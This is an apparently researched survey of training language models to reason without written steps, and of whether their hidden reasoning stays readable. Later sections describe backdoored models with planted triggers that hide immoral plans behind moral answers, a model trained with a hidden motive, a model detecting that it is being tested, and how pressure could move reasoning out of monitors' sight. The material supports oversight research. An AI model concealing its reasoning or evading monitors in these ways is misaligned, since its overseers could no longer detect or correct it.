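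Another test limited how far back the model could attend. Each equation takes six tokens. With a six-token window, the model could no longer solve the problems, but its accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous equation. Together, these tests are good evidence that the model worked step by step and passed each result to the next equation.

The model learned this method only from ordered equations. When Lin and colleagues trained the same kind of model on shuffled equations, it got only about 40% of five-step problems right. Its errors depended heavily on how many equations subtracted a variable, as in *b* = 3 − *a*. The table gives its accuracy in percent on problems with the equations in order:

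| Steps | No equation subtracts a variable | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 83 | 35 | – | – |
| 4 | 100 | 33 | 8 | 12 | – |
| 5 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

A random guess would be right about 4% of the time. Results with the equations reversed or shuffled were similar.

The pattern fits the shortcut of adding up the signed numbers in parallel. This shortcut gives the right answer for the example above, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. It fails if the second equation is *b* = 3 − *a* instead, because the correct sum is then 3 − 6 − 2 + 4 = −1, or 22 modulo 23. By contrast, the accuracy of the model trained on ordered equations varied only slightly with the number of subtracted variables in seven-step problems.

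Lack of practice can't explain the drop from 92% to 20%, because the model did far worse on the more common type of problem. In the training data, a variable follows a minus sign in a quarter of the steps after the first, so about 42% of five-step problems contain exactly one such step and 32% contain none.

The problem doesn't need many layers either. When the equations are in order, the two-round method for rotations and flips of three objects would also work here, with each subtracted variable treated as a flip. When the equations are shuffled, the network must also work out which one comes next, and training on shuffled equations taught it neither skill.

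Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in four large models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 (70 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (72 billion). They asked each model to answer three-step problems immediately. As the number of equations that subtract a variable rose from zero to two, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. It did better on nine-step problems that never subtract a variable. Results were similar when the problems were rewritten as stories about people with apples, with GPT-4o scoring 94%, 47% and 28% for zero, one and two such equations.

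In these tests, the order of the equations mattered less than whether they involved subtraction, although Yu found that reversing the order hurt Qwen's performance badly on five-step problems. These tests used two-year-old models and problems of only three steps, so they are a weak guide to current systems.

Lin and colleagues' GPT-2 models learned their shortcut from direct training, without any written steps, so those results don't show whether gradual deletion would avoid it. The closest evidence is mixed. Yu's Mistral model, which was trained by gradual deletion, computed the intermediate values in order but also failed when the equations were in reverse order.

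### Larger models, more data and better schedules

Most of these experiments used small networks, narrow data and simple schedules, so the failures might come from those limits. Lin and colleagues tested much of this for the subtraction problem. Going from 12 to 24 layers did not help a model trained from scratch. Starting from pretrained GPT-2 weights did help, but versions larger than GPT-2 Medium, with up to 1.5 billion weights, brought no further gains. On five-step problems where all four later equations subtract a variable, the pretrained GPT-2 Medium scored 2% to 8%, depending on the order. A pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights scored 40% to 69%.

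They interpret the Qwen result as the same failure, but it is a large improvement on a test where guessing scores 4%. Changing the training data had a comparable effect. Training on every possible order of each problem, 7.6 million examples in all, made the model overfit quickly, and adding new problems worked better. The table shows results for the pretrained GPT-2 Medium on the hardest five-step problems, with the equations in order. These problems subtract a variable at all four opportunities, which only one five-step problem in 256 does. The middle column gives the expected number of them in the training data.

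| Different five-step problems in training | Expected number that subtract a variable four times | Accuracy on such problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | about 100 | 5 |
| 50,000 | about 200 | 25 |
| 500,000 | about 2,000 | 47 |

Rarity therefore matters for the hardest cases, even though it can't explain the original model's failure on problems with a single subtraction. When trained on 500,000 problems, the model also reached 92% when three of the four equations subtracted a variable. Lin and colleagues argue that extra data improve accuracy only within the lengths the model has seen and don't correct its flawed method. Their results support the first claim better than the second, because a model that only strung numbers together could not reach 92% on those problems.

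Adding layers can also fail to help unless training changes. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports on models that answer logic problems directly. The models trained on problems with up to 30 predicates (the basic statements that the rules connect) and up to six steps of deduction, and were tested on problems with up to 60 predicates and 12 steps. Models with 16 and 32 layers did no better than one with 8 unless training included an additional corrective objective.

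Extra width and more attention heads helped the counters on familiar sequences, though width helped less for those that wrap at a prime. The decline on unfamiliar sequences has been harder to fix. Tsilivis and colleagues compared networks of different depths on counters that wrap at 2, 3 and 5. More layers helped the counter that wraps at 2, but the other two still did worse on unfamiliar sequences. Neither deleting the chain from the left during training nor thinning it evenly removed the gap. The test did not vary width separately, so a wider network might still do better.

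The stronger argument for better schedules is that they shorten training. The halving schedule of Huang, Zhu and colleagues greatly reduces the number of training stages for parity, but a multiplication chain is harder to divide this way.

Varied training data has the best record of any remedy on long numbers, if the 20-digit demo works as intended. It has helped less on counters. Tsilivis and colleagues report that mixing chain lengths improved results on unfamiliar sequences, but that gain came when the model wrote out its full chain.

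## Does internalization work on word problems in natural language?

Internalization works only partly on word problems. In its original test on grade-school problems, stepwise deletion raised direct-answer accuracy by 13 to 18 percentage points in three of four models and by only 3 points in the fourth. All four remained much less accurate than models that write out their steps. On nine-digit multiplication, where the chains of thought are ten times as long as in the word problems, the method had nearly the same accuracy as writing out the steps.

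### What a word problem adds to the arithmetic

In one example from Ferreira and colleagues, the model must work out how long a writer who produces 20 pages a day will take to write three 400-page books. The written steps are 3 × 400 = 1200 and 1200 / 20 = 60. The arithmetic is easy, and the difficulty is in recognizing that "how long will it take" calls for division, which isn't stated in the question. A multiplication model applies the same procedure to new digits every time, but here the model has to choose the procedure.

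The model can also choose more than one sequence of steps. The writer needs 400 / 20 = 20 days per book, and 3 × 20 = 60 gives the same answer with an intermediate value of 20 instead of 1200. Hidden-state distillation needed its mixture to handle such alternatives. Stepwise deletion probably has less trouble with them because it trains on text. Once the first equation is deleted, the model can split its probability between the possible second equations.

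The chains are short, and Deng, Choi and Shieber count a median of about 20 tokens when only the equations are kept. Two or three dependent operations should fit into a dozen layers, so the theorems on serial depth are no obstacle. A bigger limit is that GPT-2 Small solves only 41% of the problems even when it writes out its steps, so most of its errors are not due to missing steps.

### Training problems written by GPT-4

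Nearly all this research uses GSM8K-Aug for training, a set of 378,000 problems that Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 write in 2023. They showed GPT-4 examples from GSM8K and asked for five new problems at a time in the same format, with a high randomness setting for more variety. Judging by length, the new problems are a little easier than the human-written ones. The median question has 40 tokens in the training set and 53 in the human-written test set.

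Solutions in GSM8K mix sentences with equations and have a median length of 59 tokens. Deng and colleagues removed the sentences for the teacher model to bring the number of steps closer to the number of layers.

Removing the prose from the reasoning steps also matters for other methods. Shen and colleagues, who developed CODI, trained GPT-2 on both versions. A model that wrote out its steps got 44.1% with equations alone and 34.8% with prose. Stepwise deletion got 3.2% with prose, compared with the 30.1% that Deng, Choi and Shieber had reported with equations. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to the longer chains, about 62 tokens instead of 25. They deleted 4 tokens per epoch, so a typical chain was gone after 16 of the 100 epochs, and the model did not recover in the remaining 84.

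Besides being longer, prose may be harder to delete because a sentence can begin in many equally good ways, so once the beginning is deleted, the model has to guess how the rest continues. Whatever the cause, stepwise deletion's published successes on word problems all used bare equations, and ordinary reasoning text looks much more like the version that failed.

### Accuracy in 2023 and 2024

The results below come from the two founding papers. Nobody ran the distillation method on Microsoft's Phi-3 or Mistral AI's Mistral 7B.

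| Model | No CoT | Hidden-state distillation | Stepwise deletion | Explicit CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117 million weights) | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion) | 0.28 | – | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.38 | – | 0.51 | 0.68 |

Deletion closed about 60% of the gap between answering directly and writing out the steps for GPT-2 Small, two thirds for GPT-2 Medium, 43% for Mistral and 7% for Phi-3. Distillation closed at most a quarter of it.

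Mistral's 51% beat the 44% that GPT-4 got when Deng, Choi and Shieber prompted it to answer without steps. With steps, GPT-4 got 91%. But Mistral was trained on 378,000 such problems, while GPT-4 saw five examples in its prompt. Such training can make a large difference, since GPT-3.5 got 62% with steps but only 3% without them, well below GPT-2 Small.

Extra layers did not make direct answers more accurate. Deng and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, and it scored 13% without steps, the same as the 12-layer model. They cite earlier work in which a thousandfold increase in training computation raised direct accuracy on GSM8K from under 5% to only about 7%.

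The distillation gains depended on the mixture and on joint training. Without the mixture, GPT-2 Small did no better than direct training. GPT-2 Medium scored 9.4% when its student and emulator were first joined, and 13.0% when only the student was trained further. Both scores are below the 17% that the same network got on the test set without CoT. The system beat direct training only after joint training allowed it to depart from the teacher's steps.

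### Why did Phi-3 gain almost nothing?

Phi-3 scored highest of the four models when it wrote its steps, and gained the least from deletion. On about 1,300 test problems, each score near 30% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so even the rise from 28% to 31% could be partly noise. Deng, Choi and Shieber don't discuss this possibility.

Size can't explain why Phi-3 gained less than Mistral, since GPT-2 Small has a thirtieth of Phi-3's weights and gained 17 points. Depth doesn't explain it either, because Phi-3 and Mistral both have 32 layers. Both also trained at the same learning rate, with 8 chain-of-thought tokens removed per epoch. The 24-hour limit on every run should have hurt Mistral more, because it has nearly twice as many weights and so trains more slowly.

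A bad run is one plausible explanation, since changing the random seed was enough to make GPT-2 fail on 9×9 multiplication. If Phi-3 collapsed during deletion and then kept training on questions and answers alone, it could easily have ended up where it did, near the score of direct training. The schedule could have caused such a collapse by removing whatever was left of every chain after 39 deletions. The longest chains, probably those with the most steps, then lost the rest of their working at once.

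Phi-3's earlier training may also matter. Phi-3 is more accurate than Mistral with written steps (74% to 68%) but less accurate without them (28% to 38%), so its skill seems to depend more on writing the steps out. Microsoft trained the Phi models partly on synthetic, textbook-like text, which tends to explain things explicitly. This explanation is a guess, and a first check would be to rerun the experiment with several seeds.

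One later result makes a fluke less likely. When Shen and colleagues applied stepwise deletion to Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, the model scored 19.0%, compared with 30.9% from direct training. Their table also covers three other sets of word problems: SVAMP, which has simple problems with small changes in wording; GSM-Hard, which is the GSM8K test with larger numbers; and MultiArith, which has problems with several steps. All figures are percentages, and all the models except those in the "prose" column trained on equations alone.

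| Model and training | GSM8K | GSM8K, prose steps | SVAMP | GSM-Hard | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no CoT | 19.1 | 19.1 | 16.4 | 4.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2, stepwise deletion | 30.1 | 3.2 | 29.4 | 5.7 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 43.7 | 35.3 | 42.9 | 9.9 | 92.8 |
| GPT-2, explicit CoT | 44.1 | 34.8 | 41.8 | 9.8 | 90.7 |
| Llama, no CoT | 30.9 | 30.9 | 44.1 | 7.1 | 70.9 |
| Llama, stepwise deletion | 19.0 | 15.2 | 40.9 | 4.4 | 39.0 |
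| Llama, CODI | 55.6 | 49.7 | 61.1 | 12.8 | 96.1 |
| Llama, explicit CoT | 61.6 | 54.1 | 66.7 | 15.6 | 99.3 |

Deletion helped GPT-2 on all four test sets and hurt Llama on all four. Mistral, the largest model tested with deletion in these experiments, gained 13 points, which is evidence against Shen and colleagues' claim that the method fails to scale to larger models. The Llama result also comes from a single run by researchers who were testing a competitor to their own method, at a fifth of the learning rate that Deng, Choi and Shieber had used for Phi-3 and Mistral. Too little training can't explain the Llama result, because a typical chain was gone within four of the 50 epochs and the model spent most of the rest on direct answers. It must have lost some ability during deletion or overfitted afterwards.

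Shen and colleagues reported a no-CoT score of 19.1% for GPT-2, while Deng and colleagues reported 13%. With the higher baseline, the gain from deletion is 11 points instead of 17.

Written steps also have a limit on GSM-Hard, where Llama scored only 15.6% even with explicit CoT. A model that writes "3 × 400 =" still has to produce the product directly, and with larger numbers it gets this part wrong.

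### Six latent vectors in place of the equations

Latent CoT, in which the model feeds a few hidden states back into itself before answering, does much better than full internalization on word problems. CODI brought GPT-2 within half a point of explicit CoT. Accuracy peaked at six latent vectors, both for CODI and for the older Coconut. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the number of steps in a typical problem and say that extra vectors only make training harder.

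Ferreira and colleagues ran the most recent comparison, in August 2026, on the instruction-tuned 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2. They included SIM-CoT, the variant that ties each latent vector to one written step, and ECQA, a set of commonsense questions.

| Training | GSM8K (%) | ECQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model as released) | 37.2 | 39.8 |
| No CoT | 25.5 | 68.3 |
| CODI | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1 | 64.4 |
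| Explicit CoT | 61.9 | 62.9 |

On GSM8K, both latent methods closed more than 80% of the gap between direct answers and written steps. Training on direct answers made the model worse than the released version, presumably because the released version could write out some of its working.

The results don't show how much of the gain comes from the extra forward passes. CODI also trains differently from stepwise deletion, and its six vectors helped little without the loss that ties them to the written steps. There is less evidence for larger models, since the official releases of CODI and SIM-CoT include trained models only up to 1 billion weights.

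### Questions that don't need steps

The pattern reverses on ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life with explanations written by people. Direct answers score highest, at 68.3%, and the score falls as the reasoning becomes more explicit, to 62.9% for the model that writes it all out. Ferreira and colleagues built the written steps from the facts that support the correct option, treating each sentence as a step.

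Those steps differ from equations. A model can work out 3 × 400 = 1200 before it knows that the answer is 60, but it can't easily pick a fact that supports the right option without already knowing which option is right. At test time the model has to choose its facts first, and facts that favour a wrong option will lead it to the wrong answer. This would explain why writing out facts lowers accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues cite other research that found latent steps unnecessary on such questions, because removing them from the finished model didn't lower its accuracy. ECQA's explanations also didn't help distillation in the KNIFE experiments.

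A high score without written steps is therefore evidence of internalized reasoning only on tasks where the steps helped to begin with. A sensible test is whether explicit CoT beats no CoT for the same model and training data. Explicit CoT wins by a wide margin on GSM8K (61.9% to 25.5%) but does not beat no CoT on ECQA.

### Training on the answers that slow reasoning produces

In 2024, researchers tried a simpler recipe on a wider range of tasks, using the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They had the model reason by writing out steps or calling itself several times, discarded everything but the final answer, then fine-tuned the same model to give that answer directly. The training needs no correct labels. The researchers kept only the questions on which the model's repeated answers agreed.

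Internalization worked well on several tasks. When asked to join the last letters of several words, the model got 30.0% right answering directly, 44.5% with the slow method of rephrasing the question first, and 98.0% after training on the filtered answers. Discarding inconsistent answers accounted for part of this improvement, since the model got 87.5% when trained without the filter. On questions about whether a coin is still heads up after several people either flip it or leave it alone, training raised accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7%, close to the slow method's 77.2%. The same recipe also taught the model to ignore misleading hints in a question and to judge which of two responses was better.

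Grade-school mathematics was the exception. The researchers had the model write ten chains of thought for each GSM8K training question and kept the majority answer, which gave 7,461 question-answer pairs. After fine-tuning on these pairs, the model still did poorly when it answered directly, whatever decoding settings they tried. They concluded that their method could not distill chain of thought on mathematics.

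The failure was almost inevitable. Only 56.8% of the training answers were correct, and GSM8K-Aug has 50 times as many. Most importantly, the training data contained no steps, so this was a form of no-CoT training. Mistral reached only 38% accuracy with that method, even with 378,000 problems and much more accurate answers. The experiment provides little evidence about stepwise deletion, which trains the model with the steps before removing them.

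The successes mainly reflect the tasks. Joining last letters requires a separate lookup for each word, and the coin questions only require counting flips, so a single forward pass can do most of the computation in parallel. Rephrasing seems to have helped by clarifying the question, and a model can learn to interpret questions from answers alone. In a word problem, by contrast, each calculation depends on the previous one and on how the model interprets the question.

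### Harder problems and current models

Attempts to internalize the reasoning of newer models have been less successful on mathematics. The Qwen3 model that Kalwar and colleagues trained in 2026 still wrote out worked solutions to GSM8K problems, which would count as explicit CoT in the GPT-2 experiments.

General models have meanwhile become much better at answering without written steps. The UK's AI Security Institute published new measurements on December 2, 2026. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. No model the institute had tested earlier got past problems estimated at about 6 minutes. The test was not GSM8K, but a model at that level should solve most grade-school problems easily.

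The jump from 6 minutes to 40 looks large compared with the longer trend. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, tracks the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete without writing out their reasoning. That length has doubled about once a year, half as fast as for software tasks with written reasoning. Redwood Research attributes the difference to the period after GPT-4, when most progress came from reasoning in text rather than from more reasoning within a single pass. At one doubling a year, the jump would take nearly three years.

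The two measurements can't be joined into one curve because they use different questions, and some of Redwood Research's test factual recall. Both were made on general models that researchers told to answer directly. Neither shows how much such a model would gain if someone removed its written steps gradually, as Deng, Choi and Shieber did with Mistral.

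## Can reasoning that is no longer written still be read from inside the model?

Some of it can. Researchers have recovered intermediate numbers from models that reason in latent vectors, and small classifiers can often detect a planted behaviour from a model's hidden states. In those experiments, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Finding a plan that nobody has thought to look for is much harder, and early attempts have succeeded only occasionally.

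Most of the evidence comes from latent CoT models, which set aside a few vectors for reasoning. Models trained by stepwise deletion have only their ordinary hidden states, and the main evidence about them still comes from probes that found column totals in a multiplication network and successive sums in Mistral. None of the monitoring experiments below includes a model trained by stepwise deletion.

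### Three ways to read a hidden state

Researchers train a probe on hidden states labelled with the value of one chosen quantity, so the probe can predict only that quantity.

The logit lens needs no training, because it reuses *W*, the matrix that turns a transformer's final hidden state into token scores. In the blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_l$ of each earlier layer:

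$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{h}_l)\big).$$

The result, $p_l$, is roughly the next-token prediction the model would make if it stopped after layer *l*. In GPT-2, the middle layers' predictions were often sensible guesses. For example, after "GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" partway through the layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones.

The logit lens works because each layer adds to a running sum, which tends to keep all the layers in the same coordinates. But a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same answers, and the lens would then show nonsense. Even in GPT-2, the lens reveals only part of what a hidden state contains, as nostalgebraist warned.

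A trained decoder turns a vector into whole phrases. SIM-CoT's decoder, for example, writes out the reasoning step that corresponds to each latent vector. Because it was trained on written steps, it will produce text that looks like a step even when the vector doesn't encode one.

### Recovering the arithmetic

In one GSM8K problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the task is to find how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus take her. A GPT-2 model trained with Coconut answered 70 without writing any steps. The logit lens gave 30 as the top token at one latent position, 40 at a later one and 70 at the last. These are the results of the three steps a person would write.

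Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, checked how often this happens. They kept the lens's top ten tokens at every latent position and searched backwards from the answer for a complete correct chain, allowing numbers from the question as inputs. Across four models, trained with Coconut or CODI, the search found a chain for 65% to 93% of the correctly answered problems. It found chains taken from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so the high rate was not just the result of a lenient search. For problems the models got wrong, it found a correct chain 24% to 36% of the time.

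Unlike that search, their second method doesn't need the solution in advance. It takes the top number at each latent position as the result of a step, lists the operations that could have produced it, and tests each candidate by changing the question. If a 30 stands for 10 × 3, changing the 3 to a 4 should turn it into a 40. For the GPT-2 model trained with Coconut, the method found a chain for 93% of correct answers when at least one of three such edits had to work for each step, and for 67% when all three had to. It found far fewer chains for wrong answers. With Coconut on the larger Llama 3.2, the share of answers with a verified chain fell by up to 49 percentage points, while with CODI it barely changed with model size.

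This method comes closer to reading the reasoning without knowing the steps in advance, but it still assumes that every step is a single arithmetic operation on numbers available to it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also note that the models were trained on written equations, which may be why their vectors resemble equations.

A vector may also be readable without the model needing it. On two sets of logic puzzles, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models nearly always gave the same answer with the latent vectors removed. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a three-layer CODI model trained to start from a number and repeatedly multiply by a new input and add 1, keeping the remainder on division by 50. On two-step problems, the lens could read the intermediate value at all six latent positions. But swapping in hidden states from a problem with a different intermediate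 value changed the answer mainly at the marker before the latent vectors and at the first two latent positions, so the value had little influence at the last four.

With four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable. Liang and Pan attribute this partly to the arithmetic. If the next input is 10, then 12 and 17 both lead to 21, because 121 and 171 leave the same remainder, so the model doesn't need to keep track of which value it had. With a prime modulus, nonzero inputs never turn two different values into the same result, and both accuracy and the readability of the intermediate values declined. When the lens shows no value for a step, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have skipped the step, compressed it or stored it in a form the lens can't show.

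### Did the hint change the answer?

Rather than recovering sums, a monitor usually has to decide whether a model did something it shouldn't have, such as taking an answer from a source it doesn't mention. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by adding a line to each question with the user's guess at the answer, then checking whether a monitor could detect that the hint had changed the model's answer.

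The model answered each question twice, once with the hint and once without. The label was 1 if the model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present, and 0 otherwise. The monitor received only the hinted run. The test used only correct hints, because with wrong hints a monitor could predict the label just by checking whether the answer matched the hint. This would work because the latent models hardly ever give a particular wrong answer on their own (less than 1% of the time on GSM8K).

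The four models were no-CoT, explicit CoT, CODI and SIM-CoT versions of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights. At first, a correct hint raised the no-CoT model's GSM8K accuracy by 22 points but lowered CODI's by 25. Ferreira and colleagues therefore trained all four further on examples with hints until each answered more than 93% of the hinted questions correctly. Accuracy without hints changed by less than 2.5 points. The researchers saved copies of the models during this training, which let them compare the models at different levels of reliance on hints.

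They scored monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the hint changed the answer than to one where it didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The simplest monitor flags every answer that matches the hint. It catches every case where the hint changed the answer, so its AUROC is 1 minus half its false alarm rate. For CODI on GSM8K, its AUROC was 0.62, which means it falsely flagged about three quarters of the cases where the hint didn't change the answer.

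The better monitors were either language models fine-tuned as classifiers, which read the hinted question and any available text, or probes on the hidden states at the answer token. The table gives average AUROC. The monitors were trained on GSM8K and ECQA problems and tested on new data from SVAMP and SIQA (questions about social situations). The GSM8K and ECQA columns come from subtracting the published change from the score on new data, so they may be off by 0.01.

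| Model | What the monitor reads | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CoT | Answer text | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No CoT | Hidden states at the answer | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| CODI | Answer text | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Answer and logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Hidden states at the answer | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer text | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
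| SIM-CoT | Answer and logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer and decoded steps | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Hidden states at the answer | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Explicit CoT | Steps and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Explicit CoT | Hidden states at the answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

On the familiar tasks, the probe was the best monitor in six of the eight combinations of model and task, and within 0.02 of the best in the other two. It worked about equally well on math for all four models, including the one that writes its steps.

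Written steps helped most on math because an answer taken from a hint often contradicts them. In one case, the explicit CoT model worked out 20 − 4 = 16 and 16 / 20 × 100 = 80, then answered 60. When the hint had changed the answer, the last step and the answer disagreed 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On ECQA, where a mismatch means that the reasoning never mentions the answer, the rates were 26% and 7%. A model can usually find a plausible reason for any option in a commonsense question, but it can't so easily make a calculation produce the hinted number. To confirm this, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a chain from a random question wherever the hint had changed the answer, and the text monitor's AUROC on ECQA rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

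On math, using the logit lens to turn the latent vectors into text raised the text monitors' scores for CODI and SIM-CoT from 0.81 to 0.89, close to the scores from the probe and from the explicit model's written steps. On ECQA, it didn't help, and CODI's text monitor stayed at 0.77 while the probe reached 0.91.

SIM-CoT's training ties each vector to one reasoning step, but its decoder still gave disappointing results. On a problem about savings on ice cream and milk, it correctly produced 2 × 2 = 4 and 4 × 0.5 = 2, then repeated the second equation four times. The decoder failed on ECQA. When asked where the US keeps its strategic gold reserve, the model answered Fort Knox, but all six decoded steps were about people having a vacation in a house. Supervising each vector did not make the model's reasoning easier to monitor than CODI's.

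Most monitors' scores fell only slightly on new math problems. On SIQA, the scores of the two latent models' probes fell by 0.17 and 0.25, and SIM-CoT's ended at 0.53, below the 0.63 from checking the answer against the hint. The probes on the no-CoT and explicit models lost only about 0.05. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and access to hidden states matter more than whether the reasoning is written. Their conclusion holds on math, but the SIQA results suggest that a probe on a latent model can be much less dependable on unfamiliar questions.

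The high scores may also have another explanation, because the hints were correct. Once a model follows nearly every hint, a correct hint changes its answer whenever the model would have been wrong alone. A monitor can therefore do well by recognizing hard questions. The no-CoT row is evidence for this, since a classifier that saw only the question, the hint and the answer reached 0.87 on GSM8K. The probe may likewise detect how unsure the model is. Either signal is useful for catching this behaviour, but neither requires access to the reasoning.

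The experiment covers one small base model and one behaviour, which the researchers had strengthened by training. Their probes also needed labels, which they could produce only by running each question with and without the hint. Such pairs of runs don't exist for a behaviour nobody has anticipated.

### Looking for a plan

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) studied harmful intent instead of hints, training GPT-2 with Coconut on 10,000 short social scenarios and planting two trigger tokens. The first trigger was paired with immoral reasoning but a moral final action. The second had no effect alone, but the two together produced immoral actions 87.6% of the time. With only the first trigger, the model still gave moral answers 91.7% of the time, so its output looked almost normal.

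Ramjee trained probes to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the second, then tested them on runs with the first trigger against runs with none. The AUROC was 0.951 at the first latent vector and fell to 0.651 by the sixth. Ramjee interprets the decline as the model planning harm early and then suppressing it. But every positive case in training and testing contains the first trigger, so the probe may be detecting traces of that token. Merin found that even irrelevant words in a question leave a trace in later hidden states, which makes this a serious possibility, and a trace that fades with distance would produce the same decline. A control with a harmless token in the same place would have distinguished the two explanations. In any case, the probe gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it doesn't reveal what the harmful plan was.

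A tool for reading an unknown plan has to generate hypotheses about the plan as well as test them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the most direct attempt at this. One copy of the model turns a hidden state into a written explanation, and another copy tries to rebuild the hidden state from the explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that allow an accurate reconstruction, so researchers don't have to label data or decide in advance what to look for.

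Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive, which showed up as dozens of odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors who had the explanations but not the training data found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without the explanations, even with other interpretability tools. On 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the explanations indicated that Claude thought it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The true rate is unknown, so there is no way to tell how many of these indications are correct.

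In July 2026 Anthropic also reported that when Claude solves a problem silently, the intermediate steps appear in a small set of internal patterns, called the J-space, which causally affect Claude's performance. Finding these steps is more like finding CODI's intermediate sums than reading a plan, because a researcher who knows the problem can check for the expected steps.

It is also hard to know where to look. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied single hidden states from a written chain of thought into a run where the model had to answer directly. For more than 99% of GSM8K questions, at least one copy led to the right answer, often even when the written chain had gone wrong. But they tried every token of the chain at about half the layers and needed the correct answer to know which copy had worked, so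 an observer without the answer would not know which copy to trust.

Plain-language explanations have the opposite weakness, because they always offer something to read, even when it is wrong. Anthropic's explanations sometimes mention details that are not in the text, such as a white jacket nobody had described. A reader can catch such errors by checking the transcript, but there is no record of the model's unwritten reasoning to check other claims against. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. Each hidden state also takes hundreds of tokens to explain, which makes the method impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

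## Could ordinary training pressure push reasoning out of view?

Stepwise deletion removes the written steps on purpose. Developers of general models seldom want that, but they reward short answers, try to cut running costs, and sometimes object to the content of the reasoning. In experiments, rewards for brevity have made models write less and, under heavy pressure, leave out factors that influenced their answers. Those experiments don't show that the missing reasoning moved into the hidden states. The clearest growth in unwritten reasoning has come from better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.

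### Pressures with another purpose

A deletion curriculum has a definite end point, a correct answer with no steps. The training text contains the right answer at every stage, so the model always has a target. A reward for brevity, by contrast, favours shorter text without specifying what should happen to the omitted work. The model can drop repetition, skip a check, replace sentences with symbols, guess, or do the work without writing it down. Harmless cuts alone can shorten the text a lot. For example, removing the prose from a GSM8K solution more than halves its length and leaves every calculation readable.

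Cost affects training mostly through such rewards, but developers also have other reasons to favor unwritten reasoning. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, point out that standard benchmarks often score models without CoT and that concise answers are cheaper to serve. Competitors also can't train their own models on reasoning that never appears in the output. Baherwani et al. expect developers to start explicitly optimizing for unwritten computation.

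Pressure can also come from objections to what the steps say. Korbak and colleagues mention training a chain to keep to a certain style or avoid offensive text. They make no recommendation on whether companies should show users the chain, partly because companies that did so would face legal and reputational pressure to make it look safe. Training the answer to score well with a rating model may also change the chain indirectly, because the same weights write both.

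### Why the source of the pressure matters for monitoring

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal misbehaviour. The first, necessity, is that a model has to write something down when a task takes more dependent steps than its layers can perform, and current models by default write in language people can follow. The second, propensity, is that models often write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it.

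Necessity supports a much stronger safety argument than propensity. A harmless-looking chain is evidence that a model has no dangerous plan if the model can't carry out such a plan without writing it down. The chain proves little if the model merely tends to write things down, and Korbak and colleagues warn of a false sense of safety. Internalization weakens necessity, because the model no longer needs text for a task that used to require it. Penalties on content weaken propensity, and a length penalty could weaken either.

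Chains of thought have stayed readable so far partly because of how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the score depends only on the final answer, nothing discourages the model from writing "let's hack" in its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor this reasoning fragile because developers could lose it without meaning to. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* gives the same warning, and adds that monitoring the chain can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

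### Could a model internalize its steps by accident?

The case for concern has four premises:

1. A fixed stack of layers can do work that used to take many written steps.
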